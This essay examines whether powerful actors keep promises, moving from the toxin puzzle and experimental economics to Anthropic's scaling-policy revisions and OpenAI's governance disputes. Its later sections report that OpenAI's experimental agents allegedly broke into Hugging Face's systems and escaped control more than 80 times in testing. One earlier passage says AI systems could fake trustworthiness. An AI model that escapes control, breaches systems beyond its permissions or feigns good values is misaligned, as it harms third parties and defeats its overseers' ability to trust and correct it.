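Gauthier proposed that you should carry out a plan as long as you expect doing so to leave you better off than if you had never made it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, since $990,000 is more than nothing. If you learned in the morning that the toxin would do two million dollars' worth of damage, drinking it would fail the test and you could abandon the plan. MacIntosh (2022) sets out the other half of the view, that it is never rational to form an intention if you expect that acting on it would leave you worse off than never having formed it.

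Repaying a loan passes the test because the borrower is still 30 better off than if she had never promised. Carrying out a threat to blow up oneself and a companion over an open window fails it, because the man who made the threat would be far worse off than if he had kept quiet. On Gauthier's view, a rational agent can therefore give assurances without an enforcer but can't make threats of that kind.

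Whether the test requires an actor that is growing stronger to keep its promise depends largely on what would have happened without the promise. Suppose a state promises not to exploit its lead and gets cooperation worth 10 in return. If exploiting the lead would have brought it only 4, the test requires it to keep the promise. If the lead later becomes worth 40, the state would have done better never to have promised, so the test no longer requires it to keep its word. This is the power shift problem again. But if the others would have stopped the state from gaining its lead had they not trusted the promise, the state would have had nothing without it. The test then still requires the state to settle for 10, however much it could now take.

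Under Gauthier's test, a promise can therefore bind an actor that owes its strength to having made it, but not one that would have become strong anyway. Washington owed his strength to his promise, since Congress would hardly have given him an army if it had expected him to keep it. But the actor itself has to judge what would have happened without the promise, and a strong actor will easily believe that it never needed anyone's trust.

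Richard Holton offers a more psychological account in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He treats a resolution as an intention people form to withstand a temptation they expect. Temptation often changes what people think as well as what they want, so a smoker who has resolved to stop comes to believe that one more cigarette won't matter. Holton argues that it can be rational for her not to reconsider her resolution, even if doing so would change her mind.

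Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, criticises this account. He asks why the person who now has to act should not settle what it is rational to do. His own answer is that people expect to be swept along by a story about themselves in which the planned act comes next. Washington may have been an example, since his contemporaries compared him to Cincinnatus, the Roman who won a war and went back to his farm, and he seems to have liked the comparison. Holton's advice would be harder for a government or a company to follow, because rivals, advisers and new managers will keep reopening the question.

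### Why drinking may still be pointless

Michael Bratman accepts that people can have good reason to stick to a resolution, but he doesn't think this gives them reason to drink the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, as summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he proposes that it is rational to stick to a resolution if you would be glad at the end that you had done so and would regret it if you had not. The smoker meets this test, but the toxin drinker doesn't, because by evening she is ill and would have had the million anyway. The notes add that an agent who simply follows the earlier ranking seems too much like "a machine that is locked into the plan".

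Many of the strongest actor's promises are more like the toxin case than the cigarette case, because they fall due after it already has what it wanted. If it would still regret breaking its word then, this is often because it needs something more from the people it made the promise to, as oil-producing governments did.

Levy objects that intending to drink and then not drinking brings a million dollars without the illness, so it beats both plans that Gauthier compares. Gauthier replies that nobody can plan this, because a person who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. The choice at midnight is between a plan that includes drinking and one that doesn't, and the first is better by 990,000.

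Levy accepts the comparison but not the conclusion. Gauthier ranks plans by comparing their results, but if we rank acts the same way, not drinking beats drinking. A good plan can therefore include an irrational step, which Levy calls "rational irrationality". Believing that a good plan makes every step in it rational would help you win the money, but that doesn't make the belief true. Levy thinks promising yourself that you will drink creates at most a practical reason to do it, and avoiding a day of pain is a better reason not to. Hobbes would have added that you can release yourself from a promise you made to yourself.

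Levy seems to be right that there will be no reason to drink tomorrow afternoon, since nobody has found anything that drinking would achieve. But a person who would drink anyway ends up 990,000 dollars richer than one who follows Levy's reasoning. The credibility of a promise depends less on whether keeping it is rational than on whether the promiser will keep it and whether others can tell.

### Emotions that other people can see

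The economist Robert Frank argues in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can lead people to keep promises they would break if they only calculated their gains. Guilt hurts at the moment of cheating, so it lowers the payoff from breaking a promise. In the loan game, a borrower who would give up more than 120 dollars to avoid the guilt of defaulting will repay, just as she would if a court were going to take the same amount from her for defaulting.

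She gets the loan only if the lender can see what she is like. Frank thinks people often can, because feelings show in the voice and in facial muscles that few people control at will. In a later experiment, he and two colleagues let strangers talk for half an hour before playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the players then guessed better than chance who would cheat them.

The lender gains 20 from an honest borrower and loses 100 to a dishonest one, so he must be at least five sixths (about 83 per cent) sure that a borrower is honest before he lends. Suppose half of all borrowers are honest, and 90 per cent of those have an honest manner. If 10 per cent of dishonest borrowers can fake that manner, a borrower who has it is 90 per cent likely to be honest, and the lender lends. If 30 per cent can fake it, the likelihood falls to 75 per cent, and he refuses everyone, including the honest.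 A conscience makes promises credible only if it is visible and hard to fake, and in this example lending stops once more than 18 per cent of dishonest borrowers can fake it.

The more an actor stands to gain from being trusted, the more reason it has to learn to fake trustworthiness. Organisations have no face to read, and neither do AI systems whose developers have tried to train good values into them. Past conduct is better evidence of trustworthiness than manner. At the end of 1776, Congress gave Washington sweeping emergency powers for six months, and he did not use them to take over the government. But a man planning to seize the country later would have behaved just as well while he had less to gain.

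### Promises that nobody enforces

Economists have tested whether people keep promises when breaking them has no consequences. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for a single anonymous game. Player A could stay out, which gave each player 5 dollars, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could take 14 dollars and leave A with nothing, or take 10 and roll a die that gave A 12 dollars five times in six. If A got nothing, A never learned whether B had taken the 14 dollars or the die had come up badly.

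In some sessions B could first write A a note. B cooperated 44 per cent of the time without notes and 67 per cent with them, although a selfish B should always take the 14. In the sessions with notes and a second version where staying out paid 7, 38 of the 48 Bs who promised to cooperate did so (79 per cent), compared with 14 of the 43 who made no promise (33 per cent). *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the experiment with a double-blind procedure, to check whether the players had been worried about what the experimenters would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

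Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt about disappointing people. If B thinks A is 80 per cent sure he will cooperate, he believes she expects 8 dollars on average and that cheating would disappoint her by that amount. Cheating gains him 4 dollars, so he will cooperate if he feels more than 50 cents' worth of guilt for each dollar of disappointment. If he thinks A is only 20 per cent sure, he would have to feel more than 2 dollars' worth. On this theory, an actor whom everyone expects to cheat will feel little guilt about doing so.

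Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, ran an experiment to separate that guilt from a wish to keep one's word. Pairs of students in Jena, Germany, exchanged messages, and most promised to cooperate. The computer then picked one of each pair to choose between the same payoffs, in euros. In half the pairs, it replaced the other player with a stranger before the choice. Only the chooser knew about the swap, and he could read what someone else had promised the stranger. The stranger therefore expected about as much cooperation as the original partner would have. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in each experiment.

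| Partner | After promising | Without promising |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner (Charness and Dufwenberg) | 79 | 33 |
| Same partner (Vanberg) | 73 | 52 |
| Stranger with someone else's promise (Vanberg) | 54 | 54 |
| Stranger with no promise (Vanberg) | 52 | 56 |

Players kept promises they had made to their partner, but a promise their partner had received from someone else made no difference. Guilt about expectations doesn't easily explain this, because players believed that strangers who had received a promise expected nearly as much. The result also suggests that the promisers were not just nicer people, since they treated strangers no better than other players did. In Ismayilov's experiment, some messages never reached the other player. Among the people who wrote those messages, 39 per cent of those who had made a promise still cooperated, against 11 per cent of those who had not. He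 takes this as support for the idea that people want to keep their word. But an undelivered promise creates no obligation, so the result may equally mean that cooperative people write more promises.

Vanberg's result bears on the type shift problem because a new president or chief executive is in much the same position as a player paired with a stranger to whom someone else had made a promise. Those players behaved as if no promise had been made. If successors behave the same way, Washington's conscience did little to bind Franklin Roosevelt, though successors may feel more loyalty to an office than students do to a stranger in the same room.

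### Whether power changes conduct

The players in these games had power over one person each. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, varied how much power people had. In their first experiment, they made 162 students in Switzerland leaders, each dividing money between themselves and one or three followers. Leaders could choose to enrich themselves, but for every 5 points they gained this way, their followers lost 6 in total. Some leaders also had an extra option that gained them three times as much. The estimated chance of a selfish choice was 39 per cent with one follower and no extra option, about 60 per cent with either three followers or the extra option, and 78 per cent with both.

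In the second experiment, students first said what a responsible leader should do, before they knew who would lead. Only about 3 per cent chose the selfish option. Some leaders then got more followers and, later, the extra option. Among leaders who had rejected selfishness beforehand, 47 per cent of those with little power never acted selfishly in the later rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. Leaders who scored high on an honesty test behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone.

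It isn't clear that power changed anybody's character. The extra option was a bigger prize, worth 150 points more than the default instead of 50. When leaders made the ordinary selfish choice, three followers lost 20 points each, whereas a single follower lost 60, so leaders with three followers may have felt that they were hurting nobody much. Whether power changes character or only the choice a leader faces may not matter much for the strongest actor, since more power usually means both a bigger prize and more people to spread the harm across. The leaders had also only stated an opinion about how to behave, without promising their followers anything.

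If about a quarter of people break a promise for 4 dollars or euros, it would be rash to rely on a stranger's word when he could gain a country. Most people do keep their promises at these small stakes, which shows that some promises hold even when nobody could punish or detect a breach, so an outside enforcer isn't always necessary. But it doesn't show how much temptation those promises could withstand. Someone for whom breaking a promise feels as bad as losing 10 dollars will keep it when cheating pays 4 dollars and break it when cheating pays 20. These games can't distinguish him from someone whose guilt grows with the harm he does, who might keep his promise however much he could gain.

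The players were also ordinary students whom the experimenters put in charge. People who come to dominate a country or an industry have usually competed for the position, some because they wanted power. And the students had to keep their word for less than an hour, whereas Washington had eight years to change his mind.

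## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Washington, who never published a rule for when he would give up power, Anthropic published one for when it would stop building more powerful AI models. The San Francisco company, which makes the Claude models, promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, having never paused under it.

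### What would have triggered a pause

Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the ones used by laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its 2023 models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model further, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by criminals. It could release the model only if experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

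Anthropic promised to test its models each time their effective computing power had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective computing power counts better training methods as well as more hardware. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning at one test could have at most four times as much by the next, so it would still need at least 50% more to become dangerous.

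Anthropic promised to stop training if a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready. It would then decide whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write a new test and resume training. Otherwise, it had to wait until the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic ran and interpreted these tests itself. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. The Trust can choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority, which gives it some of the power of Myerson's strong court. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent. The board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy but did not need its agreement.

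### From a promise to a conditional one

The 2023 policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the pledge but widened the exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit that AI had become dangerous and press the US government to act.

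Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it kept the level 3 protections it already had. The table compares the two texts.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | Its safeguards are not ready for the model | It has a clear lead and cannot show that the risk is contained, or all its close rivals can show this and it has not matched them |
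| Who decides | The company, using its own tests | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Role of board and Trust | They receive the test results | They must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks rivals pose anyway |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The same |

The Trust gained a veto, although the board can still remove that veto by changing the policy. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments".

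The remaining pause commitment applies mainly when Anthropic is ahead of everyone else. If it has a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it is eight months ahead and regards anything over two months as significant. It would then have to pause for at most six months while its rivals caught up. In a close race it would never have to pause under this commitment, and Anthropic itself judges how close the race is.

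Revisions have continued. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

### The company's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that the US federal government had turned against regulation and that one company might not be able to build some of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded, for instance, that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

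The argument about competitors depends on what they would do during a pause. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined chance of about 5.9 per cent. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 4 per cent. Anthropic argues that if it paused, less careful companies would set the pace and it could no longer do useful safety research. In this example, its pause would increase the total risk only if the chance for each of the other two rose above about 3 per cent. Anthropic has not shown that it has that much influence on its rivals, and that influence would be very hard to measure.

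Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives a different reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments. The evidence was unclear enough that such pressure could have influenced the findings. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low, so it switched on its level 3 safeguards. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

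This is a general weakness of promises whose maker also decides when they apply. A larger penalty for breaking the promise gives the maker more reason to keep it, but also more reason to decide that it doesn't apply yet. An independent judge would have been another remedy. Anthropic's new policy does require outside review of risk reports, but only of heavily redacted reports on very capable models.

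Karnofsky also denies that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If those companies would not want everyone to pause, offering to pause if they pause too would achieve nothing.

### Whether it had ever been a commitment

A board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. But Ulysses's crew had orders to ignore him if he asked to be released, whereas Anthropic's board could release the company from its promise at any time, provided it consulted the Trust first.

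Many people had nevertheless believed the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. In an earlier discussion, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger now says he was only describing what the conditions were, and did not claim that Anthropic would never change them.

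In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that people haven't committed to anything if they "can simply change the commitment any time". He wrote that a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. Karnofsky replied that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that he had never seen it as a promise to pause even if others didn't. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people that impression.

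The critics are mostly right about the pause. As in the toxin puzzle, Anthropic got the reward first. It had the benefits of the pledge from 2023, including the goodwill of people who worried about AI, but would have to pause only when a dangerous model arrived. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and it dropped the pledge before reaching them. Habryka himself thinks the old policy was unworkable and that dropping it was correct, but that people who break promises should be held accountable.

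The policy changed Anthropic's behavior when complying required a moderate sacrifice. Karnofsky says that without something like it, the company would not have made its models so resistant to attempts to get help with weapons. Many departments with other priorities had to contribute, and staff did the work partly because missing a public target would have been embarrassing. Karnofsky is defending his own project, but the safeguards exist. The prospect of embarrassment seems to have been enough to make the company spend money and effort, but nobody found out whether it would have made the company pause.

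### Who could have made it costly

Customers had little reason to punish Anthropic. Most of them wanted better models, and a long pause would have sent some of them to competitors. Investors would also have lost money from a pause. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in a funding round earlier in February 2026 and at $965 billion in its next one. Sales growth explains most of that rise, but the weaker pledge plainly did not deter investors.

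Rivals could gain only if Anthropic kept its promise and paused. They might have punished Anthropic for breaking it by dropping their own safety rules, but they would have been responding to competition, and the penalty would hardly have frightened the company. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will now use Anthropic's change as an excuse.

Employees had more power, because a rival would have hired them and the company could not have replaced them all quickly. According to critics on LessWrong, some people had made career decisions based on the pledge. But employees who disliked the change would have had to act together, as the soldiers in Seoul did, and many of their colleagues agreed with the change. Many employees also owned shares that would have lost value in a pause.

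A court could have enforced the promise only if someone had the right to sue over it, and a published policy is not usually a contract with the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue if the directors neglect that duty. While the company is private, they need at least 2 per cent of its shares to do so, worth about 19 billion dollars at the later valuation. Once it is listed, 2 million dollars' worth is enough. Even then, a judge would be unlikely to order a pause that the directors had considered and rejected. State attorneys general have a stronger claim on OpenAI, because charity law protects its founding mission.

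Almost everyone who could hurt Anthropic financially had reason to want it to break its promise to pause. The people who most wanted it to pause could withhold little except their trust, which the company probably valued. Mowshowitz expects breaking the promise to make future agreements harder to reach, both with Anthropic and between AI companies generally.

### Other pledges

Anthropic's experience is fairly typical. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted similar policies after 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its policy allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones.

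An older set of promises is easier to score. In July 2023 Anthropic and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security, and others joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scoring guide for these commitments and applied it to sixteen companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was about 50 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting their model weights. These scores measure only visible compliance, since a company may do more than it discloses, especially about security. In July 2026 Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported another outside review, which found that leading developers had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

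Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary commitments as the weakest design. These commitments are also the main form of governance for the most capable systems. The ratings are one person's judgment, and Rost accepts that his sample can't show whether such arrangements are weak because the systems are powerful or because companies designed them to be weak.

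Companies have continued to make such promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they agreed to monitor what their models can do, keep them from breaking into computer systems, accept independent audits and have a board committee review their progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start.

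The auditors could make broken promises easier to detect, which earlier pledges mostly failed to do. But a promise binds only if the recipient wants to hold the promiser to it. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety and praised the companies for policing themselves, so they have little reason to expect him to punish them for breaking their promises.

### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether they are following the framework. A company that breaks its own framework therefore breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The act also protects employees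 who report certain dangers and violations, which makes breaches harder to hide.

Under SB 53, a developer can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Unlike Hobbes's sovereign, which could release itself from its own laws in private, the developer has to do so in public. If the law had covered Anthropic's pledge to pause, Anthropic would have had to keep the pledge or announce that it was giving it up. Anthropic announced that it was giving up the pledge even though the law didn't require it to.

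Anthropic sets out its legal duties in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. California therefore cannot necessarily enforce the promises in the policy, although the state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may cover some of them.

The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, at about a millionth of Anthropic's 2026 valuation. If a month's pause would cost a developer $1 billion in sales, the state would have to prove a thousand violations for the fines to match that loss. Schelling's house buyer had the same problem with a forfeit that was too small. Bad publicity and the risk of stricter laws probably deter companies more than the fine does.

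The attorney general doesn't appear to have fined anyone under the act. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework. OpenAI also faces a class action because its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The plaintiffs rely mainly on a computer fraud law but also cite SB 53, according to Duball.

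### The Pentagon's demand

In the same week that Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, it refused to drop two other limits, which barred the US military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon, which had a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

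Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington, while it considered the case, refused to suspend a separate order made under another law. So while the litigation continued, other agencies could use Claude, but the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic from its contracts. Both provisional rulings dealt with what the government could do to a company that refused its terms, and neither obliged Anthropic to keep its limits.

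The government was the stronger party. It could deprive Anthropic of a major customer and frighten others away, and the company's only protection was a court that the government still obeyed. Anthropic nevertheless kept its promised limits on military use while the government punished it for them, but dropped its promise to pause without being punished. Its leaders may have cared more about the military limits. Those limits also applied to something the Pentagon wanted immediately, and refusing brought the company public sympathy and let it keep building new models. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for refusing and has more hope in a company that takes a stand now than in one that promises to take a stand later.

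In 2026 Anthropic needed investors and customers, had close rivals and was weaker than its own government, so it could not have ignored everyone else. Its pledge to pause failed before the company had become stronger than anyone who might have enforced it. If Anthropic pulls far ahead, its remaining promise to delay will apply in full for the first time, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer will decide whether the lead is large enough to count.

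## OpenAI's charitable mission and the attorneys general

Anthropic's board could withdraw its promise to pause by voting for a new policy. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could not drop its oldest promise so easily, because its founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware charity. A charity's directors must use its assets for a stated purpose, and the state's attorney general can take them to court if they don't. So when OpenAI tried to free its business from the charity in 2024, it had to deal with the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California.

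### Three promises and who could enforce them

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and kept it under the control of the nonprofit's board. The directors owed their duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. Microsoft had invested more than 13 billion dollars by 2024 but had no seat on the board, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*.

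On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Nobody had seriously questioned the board's legal right to dismiss him. The employees' resistance defeated the body whose job was to impose limits, unlike the disobedience in Seoul, which had stopped a president from breaking a limit.

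OpenAI also capped investors' returns. Microsoft could earn at most 100 times its initial investment of 1 billion dollars, and any profit above the caps was to go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board could insist on this, and the attorneys general could act if the board didn't. Investors wanted the caps gone. When they put in another 6.6 billion dollars in late 2024, they stipulated that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a business without caps, so OpenAI had made a second commitment, to its investors, that penalised it for keeping the caps.

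In the third promise, made in its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. No rival was a party to this promise, and OpenAI would judge whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to success. An attorney general could argue that directors who ignored the clause were neglecting the mission, but a court would probably defer to the directors' judgment.

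### The plan of 2024 and the deal of October 2025

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and agreed that the nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

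Others were also pressing OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of its founders, had sued it, and a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta to protect its charitable assets. OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". But the attorneys general had more leverage than the petitioners, because a formal objection from either could have held up the conversion, and billions of dollars of investment depended on it. Their position was strongest before they signed, as an oil company's is before it drills. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a 41-billion-dollar investment two months after they allowed the conversion.

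The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what Bonta obtained. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The nonprofit's safety committee can demand precautions "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. Jennings announced very similar terms, and OpenAI must also give her advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

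| Promise | After October 2025 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Kept, while the nonprofit holds special shares | The nonprofit's board and both attorneys general |
| Cap on returns | Gone | Nobody |
| Charter clause on assisting a rival | Still in the published Charter | Nobody directly |

In place of the profits above the cap, the nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the new company. Suppose the old caps had let investors take $1 trillion in total. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, whereas its 26 per cent would be worth $260 billion. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under the caps but only $2.6 trillion from its shares. The nonprofit also has a right to extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up some of the difference. Still,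 the cap was the only device designed for a company that had grown larger than all others, and OpenAI removed it before it took effect.

Nonprofit control survived, but it lasts only while the nonprofit keeps its special shares. The nonprofit's own board decides whether to give them up, a weakness that Hobbes would have recognised. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, all but two of that board's 11 members also sit on the company's board. The second of those two to join, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, did so in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in the memorandum.

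The board must, however, give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. Bonta has no veto, but he could use those three weeks to ask a court to intervene. The memorandum doesn't require notice of changes to the Charter, so OpenAI could delete its promise to assist a rival without telling him first.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI 38 million dollars in its early years, left its board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust by turning the organisation towards profit. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to 150 billion dollars to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had given the money without conditions,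 so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce".

The trial did not settle that question. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland, California, found after two hours that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

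In American law, attorneys general normally enforce a charity's purpose, and a donor who attached no conditions to a gift usually has no say in how the charity uses it. Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's claim go to a jury, so a donor can get that far. But because the case was decided on the deadline for suing, it offers little guidance on when a donor can win.

The deadline is especially a problem when an organisation abandons a promise gradually. The Daily Journal reports that Musk dated the completed breach to 2023, when he says a Microsoft investment led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. A donor who sues at the first step may be unable to prove a breach, but waiting until the breach is obvious may mean missing the deadline. A dictator's allies have much the same difficulty deciding when to act. Bonta, California's attorney general,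 has more time because state law allows him ten years to bring such a case, and he reserved all his rights when he signed the memorandum.

Few donors could afford to fight a company this size, and Musk, the one who did, was a competitor. Shortly before the trial, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate him for anti-competitive behaviour and warned that his suit could undermine their agreements with the company (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*). A coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups later asked Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from the trial (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

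### After the attack on Hugging Face

Both attorneys general moved against OpenAI again after its experimental agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena. Delaware also served a subpoena (Baker 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). On 16 November, Bonta sued both the company and the nonprofit he had insisted should control it.

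The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. OpenAI had told the department that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the company says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

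Bonta could bring his two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, against any business. He has not asked the court to replace the nonprofit's directors for neglecting their mission, perhaps partly because the 2025 terms are poorly suited to this attack. The safety committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack, which happened during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but Bonta would have to show that its members had failed in that duty, which is harder than showing that the agents escaped.

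He wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant 2,500 dollars per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of the two defendants were fined for 80 losses of control, the total would be 400,000 dollars. OpenAI could be worth nearly 1 trillion dollars on the stock market, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The fines would be much larger if the court counted a misleading statement once for every customer it reached, as it might. Even then, an order to change its testing would probably worry OpenAI more.

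### How much the attorneys general can do

The complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, and a company as rich as OpenAI can hire many times that number. The attorneys general can bring in outside help, as Jennings did when she retained independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis to review the restructuring. OpenAI's nonprofit must also pay for California's experts, but only when they review a change that requires 21 days' notice. Lack of information seems to be a bigger problem than lack of lawyers. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Officials can hardly prevent the next escape if they learn of each one only when the company or its victim reports it.

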